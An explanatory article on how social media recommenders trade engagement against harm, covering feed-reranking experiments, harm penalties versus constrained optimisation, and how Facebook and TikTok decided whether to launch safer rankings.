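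### Moving posts instead of hiding them

Ranking a post lower is milder than hiding it, since readers can still scroll down to it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a browser extension moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days. The researchers found no significant change in time spent or in how much people posted and replied. People with less hostile feeds reported feeling less angry and sad as they scrolled, but not after the experiment ended.

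The same researchers found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds, a platform could move moderate political posts up in place of hostile ones and keep most of the engagement. The result was exploratory, and ten days is too short to reveal the kind of reversal YouTube saw.

The largest independent trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), lasted much longer, testing five alternative rankings on 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. An extension changed the feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments, using classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped fund that part of the trial. One moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. The other did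 the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list.

The other three rankings brought in new posts. One replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes about the two main US parties. Another replaced them with posts that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value. The last added news from reliable sources. The table shows the change in minutes per day on each platform.

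| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up, toxic down | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Bridging up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Valued by both parties | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.30 |
| Added news | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because its figures don't equal the sums of the other three columns. The paper's summary also gives 0.32 minutes as the average gain on X across all five rankings. That matches the figure for the two bridging rankings alone, so the separate results are safer to rely on.

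Moving toxic posts down reduced the time users spent on Facebook by about 7%, close to the 9% reduction in the hiding experiment. Two researchers worked on both trials, and the methods were similar, but the second trial had many more participants and took place two years later. The drop in time spent on Facebook therefore looks fairly well established, at least for people using a computer.

The same ranking increased time spent on X by 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a platform is already on the Pareto frontier. X's own ranking may have been worse for both its users and its business than an available alternative.

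The gain may have come from people switching between platforms. In all five rows of the table, time on Facebook and time on X moved in opposite directions, as they would if people who tired of one feed went to the other. The five comparisons share a control group, so the pattern is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. But if switching explains much of the gain, X might not get it if it were the only platform to change its ranking. A trial that altered only one platform's feed for each participant could test this.

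For the three platforms together, moving toxic posts down had no significant effect on time spent, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 3%. A platform would consider a 4% loss enormous, given that YouTube's temporary loss was 0.5%. Even a trial with over 9,000 people is too small to detect the effects that companies worry about.

The ranking reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.042 standard deviations, while moving bridging posts up without moving toxic ones down had no significant effect. The ranking made no measurable difference to wellbeing, and the estimate is precise enough to make a decline of 0.15 standard deviations unlikely, although the questionnaire differed from the one in the mental health trial. Moving toxic posts down may be safer for users than hiding them, or the earlier finding may have been partly chance.

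### What companies choose to publish

Most of the encouraging results come from companies or their employees, while the clearest evidence that engagement falls comes from academics. This may be partly because companies can run longer tests and adjust the whole ranking. But a company also has more reason to publicise a change that made its product safer and more popular than a safer ranking it rejected because people used the app less. If it tried forty safer rankings, of which ten raised engagement, and published five of those ten, readers would see none of the thirty that didn't raise engagement.

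Selection can also happen within a paper. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the measures that changed significantly in their live test, and total watch time is not among them, so it may have fallen slightly, risen slightly or stayed about the same. YouTube's story appeared in a book about how organisations succeed by setting goals, and such a book is unlikely to include a failed experiment.

Leaks make up for some of this. The first-month result from the minimal-integrity holdout and the results for the two Facebook predictions are public only because internal documents were leaked. Leaked documents are not a random sample either, since whoever copies them will tend to pick the ones that matter to their case. They also often lack details needed to judge a result, such as the size of the groups.

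The academic trials are less prone to this problem because the researchers registered their main outcomes before they started. But the researchers couldn't do everything a platform could. An extension works only on computers, and it can't readjust the rest of the ranking formula to win back lost engagement or change what other people post. In the hiding experiment, participants' own posts became 25–30% less toxic, so a platform that hid toxic posts from everyone would probably end up with fewer of them, though nobody knows how that would affect engagement after a year.

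### Which harms cost engagement, and for how long

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham, who also led the workshop paper, draws a distinction between low-quality and sensitive content that helps explain most of these results. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam, scams and misleading headlines, gets clicks but makes people less likely to return. Sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and fierce partisanship, also gets clicks but tends to bring people back. If this is right, demoting low-quality content reduces engagement only temporarily, while demoting sensitive content can reduce it permanently.

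Demoting clickbait and tabloid-style videos lowered engagement for a few weeks, but in the two published long-term comparisons, users ended up more active with the safer ranking. A company that cares about retention has little reason to tolerate such content if it waits long enough to see the benefit.

On Facebook, showing people fewer insults and less hostility seems to reduce engagement. Engagement fell during six weeks of hiding such content and also in a trial of about five months, which is longer than YouTube's watch time took to recover. The five-month result is an average, though, so engagement could have recovered near the end. On YouTube, the evidence that engagement falls comes from one small experiment. On X, the results are mixed, and a less hostile feed may not reduce engagement.

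Misinformation doesn't fit neatly into either category. A false headline that readers see through will put them off, like other clickbait. The spice video may never disappoint people who believe it, and they may keep coming back for more cures. Without an engagement figure for Facebook's "worth your time" test, there is no good estimate of how much engagement a platform would lose by demoting such videos. None of these experiments isolated content about self-harm or eating disorders, where demotion could have a tiny average effect on engagement even if the benefit to a few people were large.

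How much a lasting loss of engagement matters also depends on how a platform earns its money. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if it makes them spend more time there. In the model, a platform funded by subscriptions has no such incentive, because harmful content lowers what people are willing to pay. But if people value a platform for the other people on it, they may keep paying for a feed they would rather not have.

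## Constraints that put a limit on harm

If demoting hostile posts reduces a platform's engagement permanently, a fixed harm penalty offers limited protection, because a post's engagement can be high enough to outweigh the penalty. A company can instead set a limit on harm, called a constraint, and look for the most engaging feed within that limit. YouTube's goal of keeping borderline videos below 0.5% of views has this form, and so do some legal duties.

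### Three posts and two rules

Suppose a system must choose one of three posts. One rule gives harm a weight of 1 and picks the post with the highest engagement minus weighted harm. The other picks the most engaging post whose harm is at most 1.

| Post | Engagement | Harm | Score with a harm weight of 1 | Within a ceiling of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | No |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
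| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

Both rules pick B. Now suppose A's topic is in the news and its predicted engagement rises to 14. Its score becomes 14 − 4 = 10, so the fixed weight picks A. The ceiling still picks B, because A is as harmful as before.

A weight between 2 and 3 would have kept B in first place (above 3, C wins), but to choose one, the company would have had to know in advance how engaging A might become.

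Ceilings can also give odd results. If B's predicted harm rises from 1 to 1.1, a ceiling of 1 excludes it and the viewer gets C instead, with 3 fewer units of engagement. B's weighted score falls only from 7 to 6.9, so B still ranks first under the fixed weight. A ceiling therefore works well when the company has good reason for the limit, and less well when the number is arbitrary or the predictions near it are unreliable.

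### The price of harm

Most platforms would apply a ceiling to an average over many requests, which lets them show an occasional riskier post. If E is average engagement, H is average harm and c is the ceiling, the problem is:

maximise E, subject to H ≤ c

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the standard form for systems that learn by trial and error under safety limits. A common way to solve it is to move the constraint into the score, which produces a function called the Lagrangian:

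L = E − λ(H − c), with λ at least 0

The multiplier, λ, works like a harm weight, except that the system adjusts it. After each round of requests, the system measures harm and updates λ by a small step, η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(H − c))

The penalty grows when harm is above the ceiling and shrinks when it is below. Suppose every request offers the original posts A, B and C, the ceiling on average harm is 2, and η is 0.1.

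| Round | λ | Post with the best score | Harm | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | A | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | A | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | B | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | B | 1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | A | 4 | 0.8 |

From round 5 on, the system repeats the pattern B, B, A. Average harm is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, exactly the ceiling, and average engagement is 8.67.

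The multiplier fluctuates around 2/3, the weight at which A and B have equal scores. This weight is the engagement gained for each extra unit of harm allowed. If the company raised its ceiling from 2 to 2.3, it could show A instead of B in one more request out of ten. Engagement would rise by 0.2 and harm by 0.3, or 2/3 of a unit of engagement per unit of harm.

A fixed weight of 2/3 would give the same result if the system broke ties between A and B in the right proportion. On a platform with millions of varied requests, exact ties hardly matter, and some fixed weight will match almost any achievable ceiling on average harm. (Fixed weights in training can miss some compromises between prediction errors, but a feed can mix riskier and safer posts across requests.) The two methods can therefore produce identical feeds today. If conditions change, the ceiling keeps average harm at the same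 level, whereas the fixed weight lets it shift because it fixes only how much engagement justifies a given amount of harm.

When A's engagement rises to 14, a system with a fixed weight of 2/3 shows A every time, and average harm doubles from 2 to 4. With the harm ceiling, the multiplier λ rises to about 2 and average harm returns to 2, but this takes six or seven rounds, during which everyone sees A. If the company updates λ once a day, users get twice the permitted harm for about a week. Larger steps in λ shorten the delay but make the feed swing more from round to round.

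A ceiling can also compensate for some prediction errors. In the example based on X's formula, a model that underestimated reports by half also halved the penalty. If a company measures harm separately from the model, for instance by having people rate a random sample of views, the multiplier will double to make up for the error.

A ceiling on harm can't make up for a model that confuses harmful posts with harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are harmful and the ceiling allows 5. With perfect predictions, the company removes 5 posts. If only one in ten of the posts it removes is harmful, it has to remove 50. Under a fixed weight, a poor harm model mainly hurts users by letting more harm through. A ceiling shifts some of that burden to the company, which loses engagement by removing more posts and so has a reason to improve the model.

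None of this applies if the ceiling is so high that harm stays below it anyway, because λ then falls to zero and the system ranks by engagement alone. A published ceiling is therefore weak evidence of what a company gives up to reduce harm, and the multiplier λ would be better evidence.

### Filters and ordered priorities

A hard filter applies the limit to each item separately. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes one for a system that suggests places to go. The system estimates the chance that an outing's benefit will exceed its travel cost, discards every option below a set probability, and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. With an 80% threshold, it would never suggest a popular restaurant across town that had a 70% chance of being worth the trip. If no option passes, the system suggests nothing.

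Uğurel and Yabe's other filter compares an outing with the best one the person could have chosen. A pleasant restaurant can pass the first filter and fail this one if there is a better café next door. They tested both filters on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real person would have enjoyed without the recommendation.

A video feed could use the same test by weighing each video against the viewer's time. Making no suggestion would then mean ending the feed, which few companies would want to do. A filter also doesn't limit total harm. With a ceiling of 1 per post, someone who scrolls through 200 posts like B accumulates 200 units of harm, even though every post is within the limit.

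Ordered priorities put one goal ahead of another, so the lower goal only breaks ties. If the company puts reducing harm first, it picks C, and would do so even if C's engagement were 0.1 and B's harm were 0.001. Gu and colleagues similarly warn that setting a safety limit at zero can badly damage performance. If the company puts engagement first, the system picks A, and harm hardly ever matters because two posts rarely have exactly the same predicted engagement.

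Adding some tolerance makes this more practical. The system might accept every post within 1 unit of the least harmful option, then choose the most engaging of those. It would pick B here. If the only posts available had harms of 4, 5 and 9, it would still have two to choose from, whereas a fixed ceiling of 1 would leave it with none. But if posts across the platform became more harmful, the tolerant rule would accept more harmful posts, which a ceiling is supposed to prevent.

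### An average can hide the people most affected

Suppose a recommender shows Ana and Ben one post each, either A or B. Ana's predicted engagement is 10 for A and 8 for B. Ben has an eating disorder and finds the diet tips in A hard to ignore, so his predicted engagement is 14 for A and 8 for B. The company sets a ceiling of 2.5 on average harm, which allows only one of them to see A.

Giving A to Ana yields 10 + 8 = 18 units of engagement, while giving it to Ben yields 8 + 14 = 22, so the system gives it to Ben. A limit on average harm tends to direct the permitted harm to the people who respond to it most strongly, and some of them will be the people it hurts most.

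If the company instead limits each person's average harm to 2.5, Ana and Ben each see A half the time. This protects Ben, but total engagement falls by 9%, from 22 to 20, and average harm across the platform is unchanged.

Yang, Simão and colleagues, who designed a learning algorithm for worst cases, warn that limiting only expected harm can be dangerous. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) note that the policy with the best average result may be worse for some individuals than another policy.

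Gu and colleagues describe another option, which is to require that total harm stay below some level with at least a given probability. For a feed, this could mean that at least 90% of users see no more than one harmful video a week. The table compares three feeds with 100 users each.

| Harmful videos per user | Average | Users who see more than one | Average for the worst 10% | Average for the worst 1% |
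|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90 see 1, 10 see 11 | 2 | 10% | 11 | 11 |
| 99 see 1, 1 sees 101 | 2 | 1% | 11 | 101 |

Limiting the average number of harmful videos to 2 allows all three feeds. The limit on probability rules out the feed in which everyone sees two harmful videos but allows the one in which somebody sees 101.

The average for the worst-affected group is called conditional value at risk. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) show how to use it as a constraint. If Z is the number of harmful videos a user sees, the average for the worst 10% is the smallest value that this expression can take for any number ν:

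ν + (average of max(Z − ν, 0)) / 0.1

For the feed in the middle row, the best ν is 1. Ten users exceed it by 10 videos each, so the average excess over all 100 users is 1, and the result is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11.

Under this formula, each further harmful video adds ten times as much to the constrained quantity as it would to a plain average if the user is already above ν, and nothing if the user is well below it. The system therefore has to keep a running total of each user's exposure, and it becomes much stricter only for users who have already seen many harmful videos.

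Even this measure can't distinguish ten people who see 11 harmful videos from one person who sees 101, unless the company looks at the worst 1%. Smaller groups are harder to measure, since a few mistaken labels can change who belongs to them. Exposure is also only part of the risk, since someone recovering from an eating disorder may be badly affected by two videos while being far below the top 10% in exposure.

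In a study of healthy recommendation sequences, Singh and colleagues at Google used conditional value at risk to limit exposure among the most exposed users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes their method as reinforcement learning that balances a reward for engagement against a "health risk".

A company can use the same mathematics to protect itself rather than its users. Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on personalised advertising, where the constraint kept worst-case revenue above the firm's yearly target.

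### Kuaishou's constraints protect likes and shares

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a constrained reinforcement learning system that Kuaishou fully launched on its video feed. The system treats everything between opening and closing the app as one session. It tries to maximise total watch time over the session while keeping other responses, such as likes, shares and comments, above set minimums.

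These constraints set minimums for secondary kinds of engagement, such as likes and shares, so they don't limit harm. The system is still useful evidence because likes and shares are rare compared with watching, and the signals for a harm objective would be rare too.

The standard method adds the rare responses to watch time, each with its own multiplier, and trains one model to estimate the total value of a recommendation. Cai and colleagues found that watch time, which every view produces, outweighed the rare responses in this estimate, so they trained a separate value model for each response.

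They also stopped searching for the right multipliers, since each attempt required a long training run. Instead, they first trained a recommender to maximise the secondary responses. They then trained the main one for watch time while penalising it for departing too far from the first. With one secondary recommender, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ secondary recommender's probability × exp(watch-time advantage / λ)

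The watch-time advantage is how much more viewing a video is expected to bring than the usual choice. Watch time dominates when λ is small, and raising λ keeps the main recommender closer to the secondary one.

Kuaishou compared the methods with its existing ranking in a live test that lasted one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
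| Secondary responses only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the combined reward on all four measures. Comments still fell, but by less than the 1% that the team considers significant. The final training doesn't directly use the minimums in the original problem, because engineers set λ by hand and nothing raises it when a response falls below its minimum. The method therefore steers the feed towards likes and shares without guaranteeing any amount of them. A company that used it to limit harm could truthfully describe its problem as constrained and still exceed its limit.

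"Hate", a negative response that users can give to a video, appears only in the offline tests. Cai and colleagues ran these tests on the KuaiRand dataset, where users gave this response in 0.048% of views. They estimated from past records what other recommenders would have achieved. The table shows changes relative to a model that imitates the recorded recommendations.

| Method | Watch time | "Hate" responses |
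|---|---|---|
| Standard combined reward | +1.70% | +28.1% |
| Combined reward, separate value models | +1.14% | −8.5% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | −18.8% |
| Method that seeks a Pareto-optimal result | −7.4% | −57.0% |

With the combined reward, "hate" rose by over a quarter even though the method was supposed to control it. Giving each response its own value model reversed this, so the fault was probably in the estimates of rare outcomes, the same problem that joint training can cause.

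The last two rows suggest that a moderate reduction was possible without losing watch time, but that a much larger one would have reduced watch time substantially. These estimates cover the 150 most-viewed videos and are based on very few "hate" responses, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Separate modules for engagement and stopping

Some harms come more from the length of a session than from any single post, so limiting harmful posts does not address them. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) addresses these harms with a recommender that has two modules. PutIn gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. Each module keeps a running average of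 how well its options have worked, giving more weight to recent results.

The team simulated users who each combined a habitual part, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with a part that plans ahead. It varied the balance between the two parts and how addictive most of the content was. A brief visit to the simulated social network had a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which could have bad after-effects. The team ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, comparing the design with a recommender whose two modules both pursued engagement.

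With the engagement-only recommender, most users in the population with highly addictive content showed a pattern of use that the team classed as addicted. Adding PutOut made use more balanced at first, but over time many users left altogether. The balance was more stable when PutIn learned more slowly. Updating both modules with every interaction improved the balance further, and addiction then fell substantially across the user types.

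The design has no ceiling, and nobody has to specify how many minutes of use are worth one unit of wellbeing. That exchange rate still exists, but it depends partly on how fast each module learns, which is harder for an outsider to interpret than a weight. Livella and colleagues report that the paired design reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but they give no effect sizes, and the result depends on their assumptions about how people form habits. A real platform would also need to distinguish users who close the app satisfied from those who close it annoyed.

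### A ceiling on a poor measure

A constraint controls only the quantity that the company measures. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of insults but only 10% of false medical advice, and the limit is one flagged view per 1,000 views. The feed could then contain about 1.1 views of insults per 1,000, or 10 views of false medical advice. If the two kinds of post are equally engaging, the limit will lead the system to show false medical advice over insults, because each view of it counts a ninth as much toward the limit on average.

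A weighted penalty on the same classifier would also favour the false cure. The ceiling adds the risk that people will believe the problem is under control, since the measured rate never exceeds the limit. Separate ceilings for each kind of harm would help, as would having people rate random samples.

A company can also meet a ceiling on reports by making it harder to report. Facebook rewrote its bullying form, which raised completion from 11% to 82%. Undoing that rewrite would have cut completed reports by about 87% without reducing bullying. Under a ceiling on reports, the multiplier would then fall too, and the feed would become less safe.

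Some ceilings are impossible to meet. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable views will report about 0.1% harm even when no views are harmful. If the ceiling is 0.05% and the company doesn't correct for false alarms, λ will rise after every round until engagement has almost no influence on the recommendations. Chow and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, but a platform would have to check whether one can.

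### Harmful content that returns

A multiplier also falls when there is no harm. With the settings used earlier, a λ of 2 would reach zero after ten rounds without any harm. If a false cure then returned to the platform, the system would not penalize it until it had measured new harm.

In *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, Hiremath (2026) calls this replay and tests for it in simulated networks of 50 to 1,000 points, where an item spreads between neighbouring points. The test introduces an item, runs for a time without it, then restores the starting conditions and introduces it again. The main measure is the item's peak reach the second time divided by its peak reach the first time, so a value of 1 means the system has gained no lasting protection.

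Hiremath's remedy keeps two records for each region of the network. The first rises with harm and then fades. The second, called a scar, grows when the first passes a threshold and doesn't fade. Both make it less likely that anything will spread into that region. In networks with 250 points, the ratio fell to 0.33, and the system kept 82% of its reward. The ratio was 0.98 in a version whose recommender could see both records but couldn't change how items spread. Switching off the protection only for the item's return raised the ratio to 0.91.

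Ordinary penalties are almost certain to fail the test because it freezes the recommender and erases its memory before the item returns. Hiremath proves that such a system will behave the same way twice if its surroundings haven't changed. A real platform could label a video it judged harmful and keep that label for when the video came back. The result is more relevant to new copies and variations that have no label yet.

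Permanent scars also have a drawback. If a region stands for a topic such as arthritis, one wave of false cures could hold back good medical advice for years. Hiremath also describes scars that fade slowly, but the company would then have to decide how long they should last.

### Preferences that change with the feed

So far the users' tastes have stayed the same whatever the feed contained. Chee and colleagues examine what happens when they don't, in a model where the recommender never shows anything harmful. A user either clicks on a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and finds something elsewhere, and only the second choice can lead to harmful content:

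chance of harm = (1 − chance of a click) × harmful share of outside choices

Suppose users who don't click a recommendation turn to content outside the feed, 5% of which is harmful. If 60% of recommendations get a click, the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. At 70%, it is 1.5%. The feed that gets the most clicks is therefore also the safest. Chee and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding a harm penalty to the objective doesn't change the recommendations, however large the penalty's weight.

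In the fuller version of the model, every item a user chooses pulls the user's tastes towards it. For example, the most clickable feed might consist of extreme fitness videos, all within the rules, and watching them might gradually raise the harmful share of outside choices from 5% to 15%. If users click 70% of the recommendations, the chance of harm is then 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5%. With a milder feed that leaves tastes unchanged and has 65% of its recommendations clicked, the chance is 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75%. A system that treats tastes as fixed would keep choosing the first feed, and would calculate its chance of harm as 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%, lower than the milder feed's.

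Accounting for how recommendations change users' tastes is difficult. Chee and colleagues prove that one obvious method can end arbitrarily far from the best result. That method finds the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out how they will change those tastes, and repeats. Their own method calculates how changing the recommendations would alter the tastes users eventually settle into. In tests that started from real MovieLens ratings and used the film site IMDb's parental guidance to define harm, it did up to 77% better than simpler methods at getting clicks while limiting harm.

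The model generated users' later behaviour in those tests, so the 77% is weak evidence of how quickly real people's tastes change. But the problem would affect any ceiling on harmful views within a feed. In this model, the number of harmful views the ceiling limits would stay at zero even as the feed made users three times as likely to choose something harmful elsewhere.

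## How companies decide whether to launch a safer ranking

A harm penalty or a ceiling affects users only after the company releases it. People decide whether to release it, usually after a short experiment. A company can therefore predict harm accurately, test a ranking that gives the prediction a large weight, and then decide not to launch that ranking.

### What a launch test looks like

Suppose a team wants to increase the ranking weight on predicted reports. For two weeks, it tests a large increase on one random group of users and a small increase on another, and compares both groups with a control group that keeps the current ranking. The results in this example are invented.

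| Version | Harmful views | Sessions | 95% confidence interval for sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −20% | −0.30% | −0.40% to −0.20% |
| Mild | −8% | −0.05% | −0.15% to +0.05% |

Companies often limit how far an important measure may fall, and engineers call this limit a guardrail. If sessions may fall by at most 0.1%, the strong version fails because it lowers them by 0.3%, even though nothing is wrong with its predictions or formula. The company has in effect decided that avoiding this drop matters more than removing a fifth of harmful views.

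The mild version is harder to decide on, because the best estimate is within the limit but the true fall could be 0.15%. A company would launch it if it blocks only changes that clearly break the limit, but not if it requires proof that the fall is below 0.1%. Getting that proof would take about four times as many users.

The same process can also allow harm to grow. A change that raises sessions by 0.2% and harmful views by 0.5% may pass because a two-week test can't detect such a small increase in harm. After 50 such launches, harmful views would be 28% higher. Frances Haugen, who worked on Facebook's civic integrity team and later leaked internal documents, described a similar pattern to UK Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) inquiry. She said that Facebook accepts "tiny additions of harm" and weighs them against growth, and that it won't give up even half a percentage point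 of growth for safety. Her testimony doesn't include results from a series of launches, so no one can use it to confirm the pattern. She proposed requiring Facebook to publish the results of all its experiments so that outsiders could check.

One of the leaked documents, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a real test. The company wanted to know how best to slow inflammatory posts and misinformation during crises in countries at risk of violence. It planned to try three changes for a month on 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with another 1% as a control group:

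- limit how fast a post can travel down a chain of reshares
- demote reshares of reshares
- stop rewarding posts for the further sharing they are likely to cause

None of these depends on what a post contains. This was part of their appeal, because Facebook's classifiers and fact-checkers missed a lot in these countries. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside "core growth metrics", including sessions. The post describing this plan doesn't specify how large a loss of sessions would have been acceptable.

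Staff outside the engineering team can also stop a launch. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) mentions a "rigorous process" called "eat your veggies" for vetting new products before release. The company's public policy staff also helped review significant changes to the feed, so a safer ranking could meet every numerical limit and still be rejected.

### Facebook's points for comments and shares

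In December 2017, Facebook planned to rank its feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and launched the change in early 2018. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values that the Wall Street Journal found in internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points based on how the people involved knew each other.

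Before those adjustments, a post with ten likes and three significant comments would get 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 points, 90 of them from the comments. As with replies on X, insulting comments could count as much as congratulatory ones. Haugen told the UK committee that hate speech and bullying could still count as meaningful until November 2020.

According to an internal research note from November 2019 that KEYT describes, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric quickly helped counter a decline in engagement. But emphasising comments and reshares also favoured divisive posts, and the company's researchers tried to reduce this effect. They focused on posts that people reshared far beyond the original poster's friends, and on "downstream MSI", the part of the ranking score that rewarded a post for the interactions it was likely to cause as it spread.

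Facebook defended the 2018 change in a memo written before the press published the documents, arguing that political polarisation in the US began rising decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where many people use it. This is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't rebut the narrower charge that the new formula showed people more divisive posts than another formula would have.

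MSI was hard to weaken because Facebook used it both to rank posts and to judge success. Removing a term that predicts comments and shares will probably lower measured MSI, whether or not users are worse off. Haugen told the US Senate in October 2021 that the company also tied employees' bonuses to the metric. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* quotes her as saying that if "you hurt MSI, a bunch of people aren't going to get their bonuses". The article also notes that Mark Zuckerberg has contradicted her account of how Facebook rewards staff.

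According to Good Morning America, she also testified that Zuckerberg was offered options for reducing harm in April 2020 and "chose to not remove downstream MSI". She based her claim about his choice on documents she had read and did not claim to have witnessed the decision. Facebook disputed her account of the company.

Some requests from safety staff succeeded. In internal discussions obtained by the Washington Post, Facebook's integrity staff worried that giving an angry reaction five times the weight of a like would promote anger, and Nieman Lab (2021) describes managers' response to such concerns as mixed. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the leaked documents they have published. One title, marked as a launch, is about using predicted anger to reduce the effect of angry reactions on ranking. Facebook therefore seems to have released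 at least one change of this kind, though the title doesn't show how strong it was.

### The "bad for the world" model

The clearest known case of a company weakening a harm objective at launch is Facebook in November 2020. The company had been asking people whether posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis that year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be "bad for the world", especially those in the top 1% or 2% by reach. Demoting such posts would therefore affect some of the most widely seen material on the site.

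The company trained a model to predict these answers and tested demoting the posts that scored badly. According to results first reported by The New York Times and summarised by Gizmodo Australia, a strong demotion reduced sessions and time spent, so Facebook launched a weaker one that affected those metrics less. According to an internal memo quoted by SFist (2020), the strong version's results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which led the team to try something else.

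A fall in sessions changed the outcome, and the team gives that reason in its memo. Bad predictions can't easily explain the decision, because the team called the results good, so the model had apparently found posts worth demoting. The formula wasn't the obstacle either, since engineers had already built and tested the stronger penalty.

The size of the trade-off is less clear, because the published accounts don't give the fall in sessions, the length of the test or the amount of harmful content that each version removed. Choosing the weaker version might look reasonable if the strong one had reduced sessions by 5% for a slightly larger benefit, but it would be much harder to defend if the strong one had reduced them by only 0.1% and removed twice as much harmful content. The fall might also have reversed after a few months, as YouTube's did when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

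According to the Times's sources, Facebook's policy executives blocked one safety proposal and narrowed another because they feared angering conservative publishers and politicians. The sources said the executives vetoed "correct the record", a feature that would have directed people who shared a hoax to a fact-check, and limited a measure against "hate bait" to Groups, excluding Pages. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, denied that the decisions were political. If the sources are right, showing no loss of engagement would not have changed either decision.

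A few days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give Facebook's quality scores for news publishers more weight in ranking. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and very partisan pages became less so. Some employees asked the company to keep the change, but Rosen said that Facebook had never planned to make it permanent. The company evidently had a usable quality score and could increase its weight within days, so the lower weight it normally used was a choice.

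### Political and health posts

When it planned the crisis test, Facebook had already removed the term that rewarded further sharing, but only from its ranking of civic and health posts. This is consistent with Haugen's testimony if the change Zuckerberg declined in April 2020 was removing the term from all posts.

In 2021 the company went further and stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted that someone would comment on or share them, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the Wall Street Journal. The formula therefore no longer rewarded the responses that divisive posts attract, and the company didn't need to give harm predictions extra weight. Two other platforms at the researchers' workshop also used modified rankings for civic and health content.

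Limiting a change to one subject keeps most of the feed's engagement, but the protection then covers only the posts that a classifier identifies as being about that subject. If the classifier finds 80% of political posts in one country and 20% in another, the same launch leaves 20% of them under the old formula in the first country and 80% in the second. The crisis plan proposed extending the change to every post, partly because the civic classifier missed so many civic posts in the countries most at risk.

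Facebook did not always put engagement first in its decisions from 2018 to 2021. It released safer rankings, though sometimes in a weaker form or for fewer subjects than its staff had proposed. A document gives engagement as the reason Facebook limited the "bad for the world" model. The evidence for why it limited the downstream MSI change comes mostly from Haugen's testimony.

### TikTok's holdout

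In 2021, TikTok changed its recommender to break up long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. In December of that year, it announced that it was testing ways to do this. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal point out that TikTok didn't disclose that it was withholding the change from about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people.

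Bloomberg revealed TikTok's test of a safer feed in August 2026, drawing on a 14-page internal document that a court had sealed. Outsiders can read only the passages that journalists quote. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the test ran for up to a year and measured whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the document's explanation, which was that TikTok had to strike a "delicate balance" between keeping users safe and measuring how the change affected the number of people who opened the app each day.

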